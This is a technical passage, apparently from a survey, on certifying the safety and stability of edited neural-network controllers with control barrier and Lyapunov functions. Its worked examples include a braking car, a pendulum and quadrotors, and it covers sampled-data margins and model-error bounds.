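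Here the engineer can keep the same V and only needs to lower c. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) automates that step by bisection, running a neural-network verifier at each level to find the largest one that passes. The paper also applies its verifier to controllers and Lyapunov functions that another group had trained, which is similar to checking an edited network against an old V. Those checks took between 11 seconds for a pendulum and 217 seconds for a six-state aircraft model. In more than one dimension, lowering c can shrink the certified region a lot, because a single failing state caps c at that state's value of V, even if the trajectory through it would soon have turned back towards the target.

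Edits at the target need separate care because the slack vanishes there. If fine-tuning adds a constant torque of 0.02, the pendulum comes to rest at a lean of 1.1° instead of zero, and V rises for smaller leans on that side. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a controller that subtracts the network's output at the target from its output at the current state and then adds the correct resting command, so changing the weights cannot move the equilibrium.

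### What convergence costs

Since c − V is a barrier function, a Lyapunov certificate is a barrier certificate that also proves convergence. This extra requirement rules out any controller that lets the system stay away from the equilibrium, even safely. For example, a torque of −0.71 holds the pendulum still at 45°, which is 15° inside the safe limit, but the controller fails because V does not decrease. The barrier function h = (60°)² − θ² allows the pendulum to rest or sway anywhere within 60°, as long as the restoring torque at the edge is at least sin 60° = 0.87.

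Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, criticise earlier learning methods for securing safety by way of stability, which is sufficient but usually conservative. They train a policy together with two functions, a barrier for the unsafe set and a Lyapunov-like function for the goal. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, likewise use one certificate for each property when a system has to converge and avoid unsafe states on the way. (Jin and colleagues enforce their conditions only at sampled states, which falls short of a proof.)

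The certified set also tends to be smaller, because V determines the shape of its sublevel sets. Yang and colleagues give the example of the system x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1u in the plane, with u = −x and V = ‖x‖², inside the square with corners at (±1, ±1). Every step shrinks the state by a tenth, so the whole square is invariant. The largest sublevel set inside the square is the unit disc, which covers 79 per cent of it. In six dimensions, the unit ball would fill only 8 per cent of the cube.

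They fix this by certifying the intersection of the box with a larger sublevel set. At every state in the box, the verifier must show either that V is at least ρ, or that V decreases and the next state is still in the box. In the example, this recovers the entire square. V also no longer has to decrease in parts of the box outside the certified set. Dropping that requirement was decisive for a six-state quadrotor, where a gradient-based search kept finding violations during training under the older condition.

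### Combining the two in a quadratic program

A controller can enforce both conditions at each control step. In their 2016 paper on control barrier functions, Ames and colleagues choose the input by solving a small optimisation problem, which in its simplest form is

minimise ‖u‖² + pδ² over u and δ, subject to

L_f V + L_g V u ≤ −γV + δ,

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h).

Here γ sets the desired rate of decrease, δ relaxes it, and p penalizes that relaxation. At a fixed state, both constraints are linear in u and δ and the objective is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program. A computer can solve it quickly enough to run in the control loop.

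The relaxation δ is needed because the two constraints can conflict. Suppose the driver sets a cruising speed of 20 m/s, V = (v − 20)² and γ = 1. The car is doing 18 m/s at a gap of 40.5 m, on the boundary of C. Without δ, no input satisfies both constraints, because the Lyapunov constraint requires the car to accelerate by at least 1 m/s² and the barrier constraint requires it to brake at 4 m/s². With δ, the program always has a solution if h is a CBF under the same input limits, because a large enough δ lets any input satisfy the Lyapunov constraint. The car then brakes at 4 m/s² and stops at the obstacle, where V has risen from 4 to 400.

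So the relaxation gives up convergence wherever safety stands in its way, which is the right priority. It can also give up convergence where nothing stands in the way. Apply the program to the pendulum with no barrier constraint at all, and with γ = 1 and p = 100. Setting the optimal torque equal to sin θ gives

θ² = (2/p)(sin θ/θ) ≈ 0.02,

a lean of 8.1°. Closer to upright, a violation of the Lyapunov constraint costs less than the torque needed to prevent it, so V rises and the pendulum settles at 8.1°. Raising p to 10,000 reduces the lean to 0.8°, but no finite penalty removes it.

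The same order of priority suits testing an edited network. If the network violates the Lyapunov inequality somewhere but meets the barrier condition everywhere, the proof that the machine reaches its target no longer holds, but the proof that it stays safe does.

### A gate for retrained controllers

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, build the recheck into the training procedure. In their networks the hidden values η solve an equation,

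η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d,

where y is the measurement, φ the activation function, and the remaining letters are trainable weights (V here is a matrix). Ordinary feedforward networks are a special case. The equation has a unique solution if the absolute values in each row of W sum to less than 1, and the training enforces this after every update.

After training, a solver looks for a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx. Stack the state x and the hidden values η into one vector s. With biases set to zero, the next state is Fs for a matrix F built from the plant and the weights, and x = Xs. The test is whether some positive definite P, some diagonal Λ with non-negative entries and some ρ < 1 satisfy

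FᵀPF − ρ²XᵀPX + M_Λ ⪯ 0,

which means that the quadratic form of the left-hand matrix is never positive. The matrix M_Λ encodes what is known about the activation function, for example that a ReLU's output lies between zero and its input. It satisfies sᵀM_Λs ≥ 0 for every s that the network can produce. The inequality therefore forces the Lyapunov function to shrink by at least the factor ρ² at each step. The gate accepts the controller only if this inequality, a similar one for performance or a separate regional check succeeds. Otherwise training resumes, with a penalty on the violation if desired.

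The guarantee doesn't depend on how the weights were produced, so the gate also applies to a fine-tuned or patched network. However, each retraining may lead to a different P, and so to different certified ellipsoids. To keep a particular set, an engineer has to hold P fixed and let the solver vary only Λ, which makes the test harder to pass.

The theory covers linear time-invariant plants, in discrete time (x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t) or continuous time, so it does not cover the pendulum, whose dynamics include sin θ. The matrix inequalities are also global, but an unstable plant with hard input limits can usually be stabilised only from some region of the state space, and that region needs a separate check.

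The numerical evidence is thin. The certified example is a one-state plant, x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t, controlled by a network with two hidden units and weights set by hand. The solver bounds its discounted cost by 1.30x₀², about 21 per cent above the exact value of 1.07x₀². In a two-state example, a saturated controller has an average cost of 1.36, compared with 3.35 for the best linear gain found in a search. The 1.36 figure comes from 200,000 simulated starts and is not certified. None of the examples includes the loop of training, certifying and retraining, so it is unknown how often a retrained network would pass.

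### Verified neural controllers for nonlinear systems

For nonlinear plants, the usual approach is to train the controller and V together and then check both with a verifier. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on the verifier's worst-case bounds over small boxes of states, and split the difficult boxes as training proceeds. The table compares their verification times with those of Yang and colleagues, whose training uses individual counterexamples. The last column gives the certified volume Shi and colleagues report as a fraction of the volume of the box they searched.

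| System | States | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Share of box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

The quadrotor with lidar has eight states because the certificate also has to cover the error in the estimated position and speed. The verifier achieves the shorter times only when it starts from the boxes left over from training. Without them, it had not finished the lidar case after 12 hours. Since the boxes cover the whole region and serve only as a starting point, reusing them for an edited network would be sound, and probably quick if the edit is small. The shares depend as much on the choice of box as on the method, but they show how little of the state space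 a proof may cover once a system has six or eight states. Both groups name dimension as their main limitation.

For continuous-time systems, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, and verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear inequalities. A more flexible V does not always help. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several neural forms of V with a plain quadratic. On the pendulum, their best network certified an average area of 821, against 324 for the quadratic, but on path tracking the quadratic certified the larger area, 56 against 24. They measured these areas after enlarging the verified box ring by ring without retraining, a step that would also work for an edited controller.

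Most of these proofs exclude a region around the target, where V' approaches zero and numerical bounds cannot establish its sign. In continuous time, this does not compromise safety if the excluded region is a small sublevel set of V, because V decreases on its boundary and a trajectory that enters cannot leave. In discrete time, safety requires checking that no single step leads from the excluded region to outside the certified set. Where convergence to the exact target matters, the work on the levitated ball covers the excluded region by checking the linearised closed loop near the target, whose eigenvalues all have real parts of −7.5 or less, and *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) claims a certificate that includes this region.

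Lyapunov stability has also become a standard test problem for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which tools must certify a planar quadrotor's controller on randomly chosen rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network so that more tools can handle it. A proof therefore applies to the network's approximation of the quadrotor, and extending it to the real machine would require a bound on the approximation error.

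## What the dynamics must satisfy

Barrier and Lyapunov tests rely on properties of the machine that are easy to overlook because the car and the pendulum have most of them. If one of these properties is missing, an engineer who knows the equations of motion exactly can still approve an unsafe edit. We assume here that the equations are exact and hold at every state of interest, and we discuss model error, disturbances and bounded domains later.

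### One trajectory from each state

Take the system x' = u with the safe set x ≥ 0, so h = x. An edit changes the control law to u = −√|x|. The command is zero at the boundary, so h' = 0 there and Nagumo's condition holds. But x(t) = −t²/4 solves the equation for t ≥ 0, since its derivative, −t/2, equals −√(t²/4). This trajectory starts at 0 and leaves the safe set immediately.

The constant x = 0 is also a solution, and so is every trajectory that stays at 0 for some time and then leaves. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) gives the mirror image, x' = √|x|, as a standard example of an equation with infinitely many solutions from one state. Starting further inside doesn't avoid this, because from x = 1 the state reaches 0 after two seconds, and from then on the equation no longer determines the trajectory.

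The locally Lipschitz condition in Nagumo's theorem rules out such cases. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) meets this condition by requiring f, g and the controller to be locally Lipschitz. The edited law does not meet it because its slope is infinite at x = 0.

Whether the CBF condition rules out this edit depends on α and on where the engineer checks the condition. With α(h) = ah, the condition becomes √x ≤ ax, which fails for every positive x below 1/a². With α(h) = √h, the condition holds everywhere in C and fails only outside C, where h falls when it should rise. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) gives a similar example in which checking the condition only in C leads to a false proof.

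They also work out exactly which bounds are strong enough. Suppose h' ≥ −μ(h) on an open region around C, where μ is continuous, zero at zero and positive just below zero. At the fastest rate this permits, h falls from 0 to −ε in a time of

∫ dw/μ(w), taken from −ε to 0.

If the integral is infinite, h cannot fall below zero, so C is invariant. The integral is infinite for μ(w) = a|w| but only 2√ε for μ(w) = √|w|. The condition also doesn't require h to rise outside C. A car that always brakes at exactly 4 m/s² has h' = 0 everywhere, so it satisfies this condition with μ = 0, although it fails the ordinary CBF condition outside C.

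### Edits that make the controller jump

ReLU networks stay Lipschitz under fine-tuning, but abrupt patches, hard switches between two networks, and output stages that round to a few levels break the Lipschitz condition.

A safety filter can also make the closed loop lose local Lipschitz continuity. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) describes a quadratic program whose solution is continuous but not locally Lipschitz. The closed loop satisfies Nagumo's condition for the set x₂ ≤ 0, yet both (t/2, 0) and (t/2, t²/8) are solutions from the origin, and the second leaves the set. The paper proves that this cannot happen if, at every state in the set, some input satisfies all the constraints strictly and the rank of each group of constraint rows stays constant nearby. Without a strictly admissible input, the command can jump. For example, minimising u²/2 − 2u subject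 to xu ≤ 0 gives u = 2 for x ≤ 0 and u = 0 for x > 0.

For discontinuous controllers, control theorists usually adopt Aleksei Filippov's definition of a solution. Under it, the velocity at a state on a switching surface may be any weighted average of the velocities at states arbitrarily close by, ignoring sets of zero volume. *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (2024) defines a system as safe when all its Filippov solutions stay in C. Its model also covers machines whose own dynamics are discontinuous, for instance because of dry friction.

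The test must also move from the boundary of C to the states just outside it. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* shows that C is invariant if h' ≥ 0 for every Filippov velocity at every state just outside C. *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions* (2019) likewise finds that, for systems whose velocity can take a range of values, invariance depends on the behaviour outside the set rather than at its boundary.

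Suppose the car's edited network brakes at 3.5 m/s², and an engineer patches it to brake at 4.5 m/s² only where h = 0. Nagumo's condition now holds at every boundary state. But the boundary is a curve with zero area, so the patch does not change the Filippov solutions. When the car is traveling at 20 m/s, h still falls through zero at 2.5 m/s.

A patch with hard edges can still be safe if the commands on both sides of each edge satisfy the CBF condition, with a linear α, on an open region around C. Because h' is linear in the velocity, every weighted average of the velocities also satisfies the condition. So h' ≥ −ah holds at almost every moment along every Filippov solution, and the comparison argument still applies. Alternatively, the engineer can fade the patch in over a few metres, which restores the Lipschitz property.

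### When the input does not appear in h'

If the car's barrier function is the gap itself, h = p, the barrier condition gives the same result at a given state for every edit, because h' = −v doesn't contain the braking u. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition is v ≤ 0.5p. At 20 m/s, it holds for every command when the gap is 60 m, including hard acceleration, and fails for every command when the gap is 30 m, including full braking.

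The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate h along the dynamics before the input appears. For the system p'' = u, the function h = p has relative degree 2. A relative degree of 2 is common in mechanical systems, where forces change the acceleration but obstacles restrict the position.

Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, introduce high-order CBFs with a similar car-following example. They build a chain of functions, which for relative degree 2 is

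ψ₀ = h,

ψ₁ = ψ₀' + α₁(ψ₀),

ψ₂ = ψ₁' + α₂(ψ₁).

For the car, with α₁(r) = a₁r and α₂(r) = a₂r, this gives

ψ₁ = a₁p − v,

ψ₂ = u − (a₁ + a₂)v + a₁a₂p.

An input is admissible if it makes ψ₂ ≥ 0. If ψ₂ ≥ 0 at all times, then ψ₁' ≥ −a₂ψ₁, so ψ₁ stays non-negative if it starts non-negative. Then p' ≥ −a₁p, so p also stays non-negative if it starts non-negative. The function h is a high-order CBF if, at every state where ψ₀ and ψ₁ are both non-negative, some permitted input makes ψ₂ ≥ 0.

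The guarantee covers only states that lie in all of these sets, as *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also notes. For the car, these are the states with p ≥ 0 and v ≤ a₁p. On the edge where v = a₁p, the condition requires u ≥ a₁v. With braking limited to 5 m/s² and speeds up to 20 m/s, a₁ can be at most 0.25, so at 20 m/s the certified set begins at 80 m instead of 50 m.

Choosing α₁(p) = √(8p) recovers the lost 30 m. The edge is then v = √(8p), which is the boundary of the original set C, and the braking required there is 4 m/s². The square root has no derivative at p = 0, so the theorem doesn't cover the moment when the car comes to rest against the obstacle. Xiao and Belta simulate a cruise controller with square-root, linear and quadratic functions and report that the results depend heavily on which one they use.

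To test an edit, the engineer checks that the starting state satisfies ψ₁ ≥ 0 and then uses ψ₂ as the slack. At 100 m and 20 m/s, with a₁ = a₂ = 0.25, ψ₂ = u − 3.75. If the network brakes at 4.5 m/s² in that state, an edit can reduce the braking by up to 0.75 m/s² before ψ₂ becomes negative.

If h = 0 and h' < 0 at the start, ψ₁ is negative for every α₁, so no choice of α₁ can keep the system safe. When h is positive, some α₁ always makes ψ₁ nonnegative, but it may require a larger control input than the system can supply. At 30 m and 20 m/s, a₁ = 2/3 puts the car on the edge of the set, where it would have to brake at 13.3 m/s². Xiao and Belta reduce such conflicts by scaling the α functions down. For the car, a smaller a₁ lowers the required braking but excludes starting states like this one.

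The construction can also fail if the coefficient of the input is zero at some states. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives a system in which this coefficient is −z₁ and shows that no function that keeps the output within the desired margin can be a high-order CBF. In the car's original test, the coefficient v/4 is zero when the car is at rest, but h' is then also zero, so the condition still holds throughout C.

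Hardware changes can raise the relative degree. If new brakes follow the command c with a lag, so that u' = (c − u)/τ, then c does not appear in h' even for h = p − v²/8. A test of the network's commands then needs one more derivative in the chain.

### Brakes that are too weak

Even brakes in good order can be too weak for a badly chosen h. Suppose the engineer sets b = 6 in h = p − v²/(2b), hoping for a larger certified set. Then

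h' = v(u − 6)/6,

and on the boundary the car must brake at 6 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 5. At 20 m/s the boundary is at 33.3 m. Even under full braking h falls at 3.3 m/s there, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.2 m/s.

An engineer can check whether h is a control barrier function (CBF) before testing any network. If each input uᵢ lies between −ūᵢ and ūᵢ, the largest value of L_g h u is the sum of |L_g h|ᵢ ūᵢ over the inputs. The function h is a CBF exactly when L_f h plus this sum is at least −α(h) at every relevant state.

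For simple machines one can find a suitable h by hand, as with b = 4. Another method, from *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020), extends the manoeuvre-based construction in the survey by Ames and colleagues. It fixes a backup controller and builds a controlled invariant set from the trajectories that controller produces. If the backup controller stays within the input limits, its commands provide a permitted input at every state in the set. The backup controller updates its command only at fixed intervals, as a computer would. This makes h non-differentiable at some points, so the paper requires the CBF condition only almost everywhere.

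For polynomial dynamics, a computer can search for the barrier. Chaubey and colleagues look for a polynomial B and a control law u_B together. The law u_B serves only as a witness that permitted inputs exist, and the machine never runs it. For the car, two of the conditions are

5 − u_B − μB ≥ 0,

B' + λB ≥ 0 under u = u_B,

where μ and λ are additional unknown polynomials and μ is never negative. Wherever B ≥ 0, the first line keeps u_B within the brake limit. Wherever B = 0, the second is Nagumo's condition. B = p − v²/8 satisfies both, with u_B = 4 and μ = λ = 0. A third condition makes B negative at unsafe states.

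To prove that a polynomial is never negative, the solver writes it as a sum of squares of other polynomials. This is a convex problem as long as the unknowns do not multiply one another. Here they do, so the method alternates between searching for B with u_B, μ and λ fixed and searching for u_B, μ and λ with B fixed. The set defined by each new B must also contain the previously certified set.

### Commands held between samples

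A digital controller measures the state every T seconds and holds its command in between, so h can fall before the next update. Coasting for 0.1 s at 20 m/s, for example, reduced the car's h by 2 m. A command that is admissible when issued can also become inadmissible before the next update. With a = 0.5, coasting just satisfies the CBF condition at 90 m, but 0.1 s later, at 88 m, the condition requires braking at 0.2 m/s².

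Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, tighten the condition at the sampling instants so that it covers the intervals too. One version, which refines earlier work, adds a margin of

ν = lTΔ

to the right-hand side. Here Δ is the greatest speed at which the state can move. The constant l adds up the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h (multiplied by the largest input) and α(h). For the car, with speeds up to 20 m/s, commands from 0 to 5 m/s², α(h) = 0.5h and T = 0.1 s, l is 4.8 and Δ is 20.6, so ν = 9.9 m/s. On the boundary at 20 m/s the car would have to brake at about 6 m/s², so the test would reject every controller.

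A second version uses the curvature of h along the trajectory. Let η ≥ 0 be a bound on −h'' during the interval, and let γ lie between 0 and 1. The condition at each sample is

h' ≥ −(γ/T)h + Tη/2.

After a time τ ≤ T, h has lost at most what its initial slope and worst curvature allow, so

h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h(0) + ητ(T − τ)/2,

and both terms are non-negative. For the car under a constant command, h'' = u(4 − u)/4. The worst case is u = 5, which gives η = 1.25 and a margin of only 0.06 m/s. On the boundary at 20 m/s the required braking is 4.01 m/s². (Below 0.25 m/s it exceeds the brake limit, but a car that slow can stop within a centimetre.)

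Breeden and colleagues prove that the curvature margin is at most half the Lipschitz margin. For the car, it is less than a hundredth of the Lipschitz margin. In their simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation, the new conditions let the machines complete tasks that were infeasible under the older condition.

Because the command is held constant within each interval, the trajectory is unique even if the edited network's output jumps from one state to the next. A patch that introduces such jumps therefore needs no special treatment under the sampled-data test.

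Another option is to tolerate small violations of the safe set. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a slightly larger set stays invariant if the error from holding the command between samples is small enough, which fast sampling can ensure.

### The discrete-time condition

One can also treat the machine as a discrete-time system from the start and require

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

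In *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025), Liu, Alan and colleagues state the invariance theorem for systems of the form x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + g(x_k)u_k, with an extra margin for bounded disturbances. They assume a compact state space and a Lipschitz barrier function. The controller does not need to be continuous, because the current state, input and disturbance together determine the next state.

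This condition is generally not linear in the input, even when the dynamics are. It evaluates h at the next state, which depends on u, so any curvature in h carries over to u. For the car,

h(x_{k+1}) = h(x_k) + Tv(u − 4)/4 + T²u(4 − u)/8,

which contains u². At T = 0.1 s the last term is at most about 6 mm in size and hardly matters.

In discrete time, the set of admissible inputs can be non-convex even when the dynamics are linear. Let a robot move along a line by x_{k+1} = x_k + u, with an obstacle between −1 and 1, and take h = x² − 1. At x = 2 with γ = 1, the condition is (2 + u)² ≥ 1, so an input is admissible if u ≥ −1 or u ≤ −3. An input from the second range drives the robot through the obstacle between samples. The inputs 0 and −4 are both admissible, but their average, −2, puts the robot in the middle of the obstacle. Breeden and colleagues avoid this by replacing h at the next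 state with a linear approximation, and they bound the error with a curvature term.

### What control-affine form buys

In continuous time, control-affine dynamics make the CBF condition linear in u at each state. The admissible inputs are then the part of a half-space that lies within the input limits, and a quadratic program can find the admissible command closest to the network's own. Any average of two admissible commands is also admissible, so an engineer can blend the commands of an old and a new network without creating violations if both networks' commands are admissible. The tolerance formula, s/‖L_g h‖, gives the exact size of the largest change to the command that is safe in every direction.

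Nagumo's theorem and the comparison argument require none of this, since they concern only the closed loop. For general dynamics x' = F(x, u), an engineer can still substitute the edited network's command for u, compute h' and compare it with −α(h).

Finding safe commands and measuring tolerances are harder when the dynamics are not affine in the command. Suppose the network commands a brake pressure c, and the wheels begin to lock when the pressure is too high, so that the deceleration is 10c/(1 + c²). It peaks at 5 m/s² when c = 1. On the boundary of C the car needs 4 m/s², so c must lie between 0.5 and 2. A higher pressure can be unsafe, since c = 3 gives only 3 m/s². Calculating the tolerance now requires a Lipschitz constant for the deceleration, which is 10 here. At c = 1 the deceleration exceeds the requirement by 1 m/s², so the calculated tolerance is 0.1, although c could safely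 fall by 0.5 or rise by 1.

If the dynamics are not affine in the command c, a standard remedy is to treat the rate of change of c as the input. The extended dynamics are then control-affine, but the relative degree goes up by one. Testing the network also requires knowing how fast its command changes along the trajectory.

### Lifting robot dynamics to polynomials

The sum-of-squares search needs polynomial dynamics, and most robots rotate, which brings in sines and cosines. In September 2026 Chaubey and colleagues dealt with this by adding variables to the state. For a wheeled robot with heading θ, forward speed v and turning rate ω, they set c = cos θ and s = sin θ. The chain rule gives

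c' = −sω, s' = cω,

and the position changes at the rates cv and sv. All of these are polynomials. The new variables satisfy c² + s² = 1, which the search imposes as a constraint. The lifted model is exact: if c and s start with the right values, its trajectories reproduce those of the original robot. The same approach works for many systems with exponentials, roots or hyperbolic functions.

The usual alternative divides the range of headings into sectors and replaces the sine and cosine in each with a straight line plus an error bound. The error can reach 0.21 with four sectors and still 0.019 with sixteen. The angle also jumps between −180° and 180°, which are the same heading. Without an extra constraint, the computed barrier had opposite signs at these two angles for 39 per cent of the sampled states, so the same physical state was both inside and outside the certified set.

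Chaubey and colleagues compared the two approaches on a vehicle that turns and accelerates (five states) and a planar multirotor (six states). Both systems had limited inputs and had to avoid a disc of radius 0.1. The table gives the share of 10,000 sampled states that were certified and the computing time the search took to nearly converge.

| System | Model | Share certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
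| Turning vehicle | 4 sectors | 45.3% | 6.1 min |
| Turning vehicle | 16 sectors | 51.1% | 32.8 min |
| Turning vehicle | lifted | 55.9% | 5.9 min |
| Multirotor | 4 sectors | 49.4% | 35.4 min |
| Multirotor | 16 sectors | 51.9% | 170.3 min |
| Multirotor | lifted | 56.0% | 114.4 min |

With sixteen sectors, lifting replaces 64 invariance conditions with one, but it adds a state. On the multirotor, the four-sector search was faster than the lifted one but certified less. A second method, which builds a series of barriers for fixed commands, also did better with lifting. Given 1,000 sample states, it certified over 99 per cent of the test states with six or seven barriers per system. Under the sector model, it certified 98 per cent with 26 barriers on one system and 94 per cent with 15 on the other. FOSSIL 2.0, a tool that searches for neural certificates, reportedly failed to finish on either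 system within 10,000 seconds.

They then used the barriers from the joint search in a safety filter that updated every 0.05 s, with the curvature margin from Breeden and colleagues. No simulated run entered the obstacle under either model. The turning vehicle reached its goal in all 500 runs with the lifted barrier, but in only 92 with the sixteen-sector one. The difference was small for the multirotor, which reached its goal in 386 of 443 runs with the lifted barrier and 366 with the sixteen-sector one.

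The synthesis comes with a proof, but Chaubey and colleagues have not yet proved that the filter keeps the system safe between samples, because they estimated the curvature bound η by numerical search. This matters because the turning vehicle typically passed within about a millimetre of the obstacle. They also haven't proved that the filter will always find an admissible command. That proof would require the witness u_B to push the state inwards on the boundary fast enough to cover the curvature margin, and imposing this condition during synthesis would shrink the certified set.

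## When the dynamics are learned or only partly known

The car's equations leave out the slope of the road, air drag and tyre slip. Engineers often fit a model to data to capture such effects, and the fitted model is still wrong by some unknown amount. Write the true dynamics as

x' = f̂(x, u) + ε(x, u),

where f̂ is the model and ε the model error. A proof about f̂ covers the machine only if it allows for ε, and because ε depends on the command, an edit to the controller can change the error as well.

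### A margin for model error

A function h is a robust CBF with margin r if, at every state in a region around C, some permitted input satisfies

∇h(x)·f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r,

where γ is a positive constant. The corresponding condition for a robust CLF, with a decay rate c > 0, is

∇V(x)·f̂(x, u) + cV(x) ≤ −‖∇V(x)‖ r.

An error of size at most r can lower h' by at most ‖∇h‖ r, and the margin covers exactly that amount, so h' ≥ −γh and V' ≤ −cV hold on the true machine. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the error only has to stay below r along the trajectory the machine follows, not at every state and input.

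Suppose an unmodelled slope changes the car's deceleration by up to 0.2 m/s². On the boundary at 20 m/s, ‖∇h‖ is 5.1, so the condition is 5(u − 4) ≥ 1.02, and the car must brake at 4.2 m/s² instead of 4. At 1 m/s it must brake at 4.8 m/s², and below about 0.8 m/s the requirement exceeds the brake limit. The requirement rises at low speed because the norm also allows for an error in p' = −v, which is exact. If the engineer knows that only the deceleration is uncertain, she can replace ‖∇h‖ r with (v/4)r, which makes the requirement 4.2 m/s² at every speed.

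The margin reduces the slack. At 50 m and 20 m/s, a network that brakes at 4.5 m/s² has a tolerance of 0.5 m/s² without the margin. With the norm-based margin, the tolerance is (2.5 − 1.02)/5 ≈ 0.3 m/s², provided that r still bounds the error after the edit.

### Why an edit can invalidate the error bound

An edited controller issues different commands at the same states, so the machine reaches different states. A brake model fitted to gentle stops may be far less accurate in hard ones. If the engineer measured r during gentle stops, an edit that makes the controller brake harder to satisfy the robust condition may produce model errors larger than r.

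Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, estimate r by conformal prediction, which, as described earlier, takes a high order statistic of the errors in past runs. They assume that the new run's error is exchangeable with the past errors, meaning that reordering the errors would not change their joint distribution. They explicitly allow the controller to differ between runs, but changing the controller can break exchangeability.

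A numerical version of the earlier one-state example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues shows how badly this can fail. The true dynamics are x' = −(1 + x)u and the model is x' = u, so the model error is −(2 + x)u. Each run starts at a random point between 0 and 1, lasts T = 2 seconds, and is safe while x ≥ 0.

The original policy always applies u = −0.3. The true system then follows x' = 0.3(1 + x), so x only increases and every run is safe. The error is largest at the end of each run, where it equals

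0.3(1 + (1 + x(0))e^{0.6}).

This lies between 0.85 and 1.39, depending on the start. For a failure rate of α = 0.1, the margin is the 90 per cent quantile, which corresponds to x(0) = 0.9:

r = 0.3(1 + 1.9e^{0.6}) ≈ 1.34.

The updated policy picks the command closest to −0.3 that satisfies the robust condition, u + γx ≥ r. With γ = 0.5 and x between 0 and 1, that command is u = 1.34 − 0.5x, which is always positive. The true system therefore moves towards the boundary at a rate of (1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x). Even a run that starts at x = 1 leaves the safe set after 0.63 seconds, so every run fails. The error is at least 2.5 from the start, nearly twice the margin meant to cover it.

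A larger margin would only strengthen the push towards the boundary.

Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest relaxing exchangeability by weighting the old runs by their similarity to the new one. The guaranteed probability is then reduced by a term that measures the remaining difference. No choice of weights works in this example. The old and new errors never overlap, so the difference takes its maximum value, and the guaranteed probability is 0.9 minus the total weight of the old runs. The method returns a finite margin only if that weight is at least 0.9, which makes the guaranteed probability zero or less.

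### Adding the effect of the edit to the margin

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead bound how much a change of policy can increase the error, and add this amount to the margin. Their procedure works in episodes:

1. Run the current policy from n independent random starts and record the largest model error in each run.
2. Take the k-th smallest of these errors as the threshold q, with k = ⌈(1 − ᾱ)n⌉ and ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).
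3. Bound the increase M in a run's largest error when the new policy replaces the old one from the same start.
4. Choose a new margin r ≥ q + M and use a policy that satisfies the robust condition with this r.
5. Repeat with fresh runs under the new policy.

The second step is stricter than ordinary conformal prediction. With 200 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it uses the 198th smallest error, while the ordinary rule uses the 181st. It also requires ᾱ > 0, which means at least 150 runs at these values of α and δ, or about 15,000 if α is 0.01 instead.

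For the third step, let m be the largest difference between the two policies' commands at any state in a bounded region Ω, which must contain all the trajectories. Let L_x and L_u be Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics with respect to the state and the command, and let L_π be that of the policies. Two runs from the same start then move apart at a rate of at most Λ times their present distance plus L_u m, where Λ = L_x + L_u L_π. By Grönwall's inequality, which bounds such self-reinforcing growth, their distance after T seconds is at most

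(L_u/Λ)(e^{ΛT} − 1) m.

The model error has its own Lipschitz constants, L_εx and L_εu. Combining them with this distance gives M = β_T m, where

β_T = L_εu + (L_εx + L_εu L_π)(L_u/Λ)(e^{ΛT} − 1).

The fourth step is circular if the policy itself depends on r, as in the example. The implicit rule deals with this by searching for the smallest r that satisfies

r ≥ q + β_T m(r),

where m(r) is the change in commands that the new margin would cause. If commands change by at most L_U per unit of margin, set κ = β_T L_U. For κ < 1, the explicit rule gives the new margin directly from the current one, r_j:

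r = (q − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q ≥ r_j,

r = (q + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q < r_j.

Suppose the latest threshold is q = 1.4 and κ = 0.3. A current margin of 2 then falls to 1.54, while a margin of 1 rises to 1.57. With κ = 0.8, the margin of 1 would have to rise to 3, because the increase must also cover the extra error it causes. The convergence proof requires κ < 1/3, and even then the margin settles only to within an error that depends on the number of runs.

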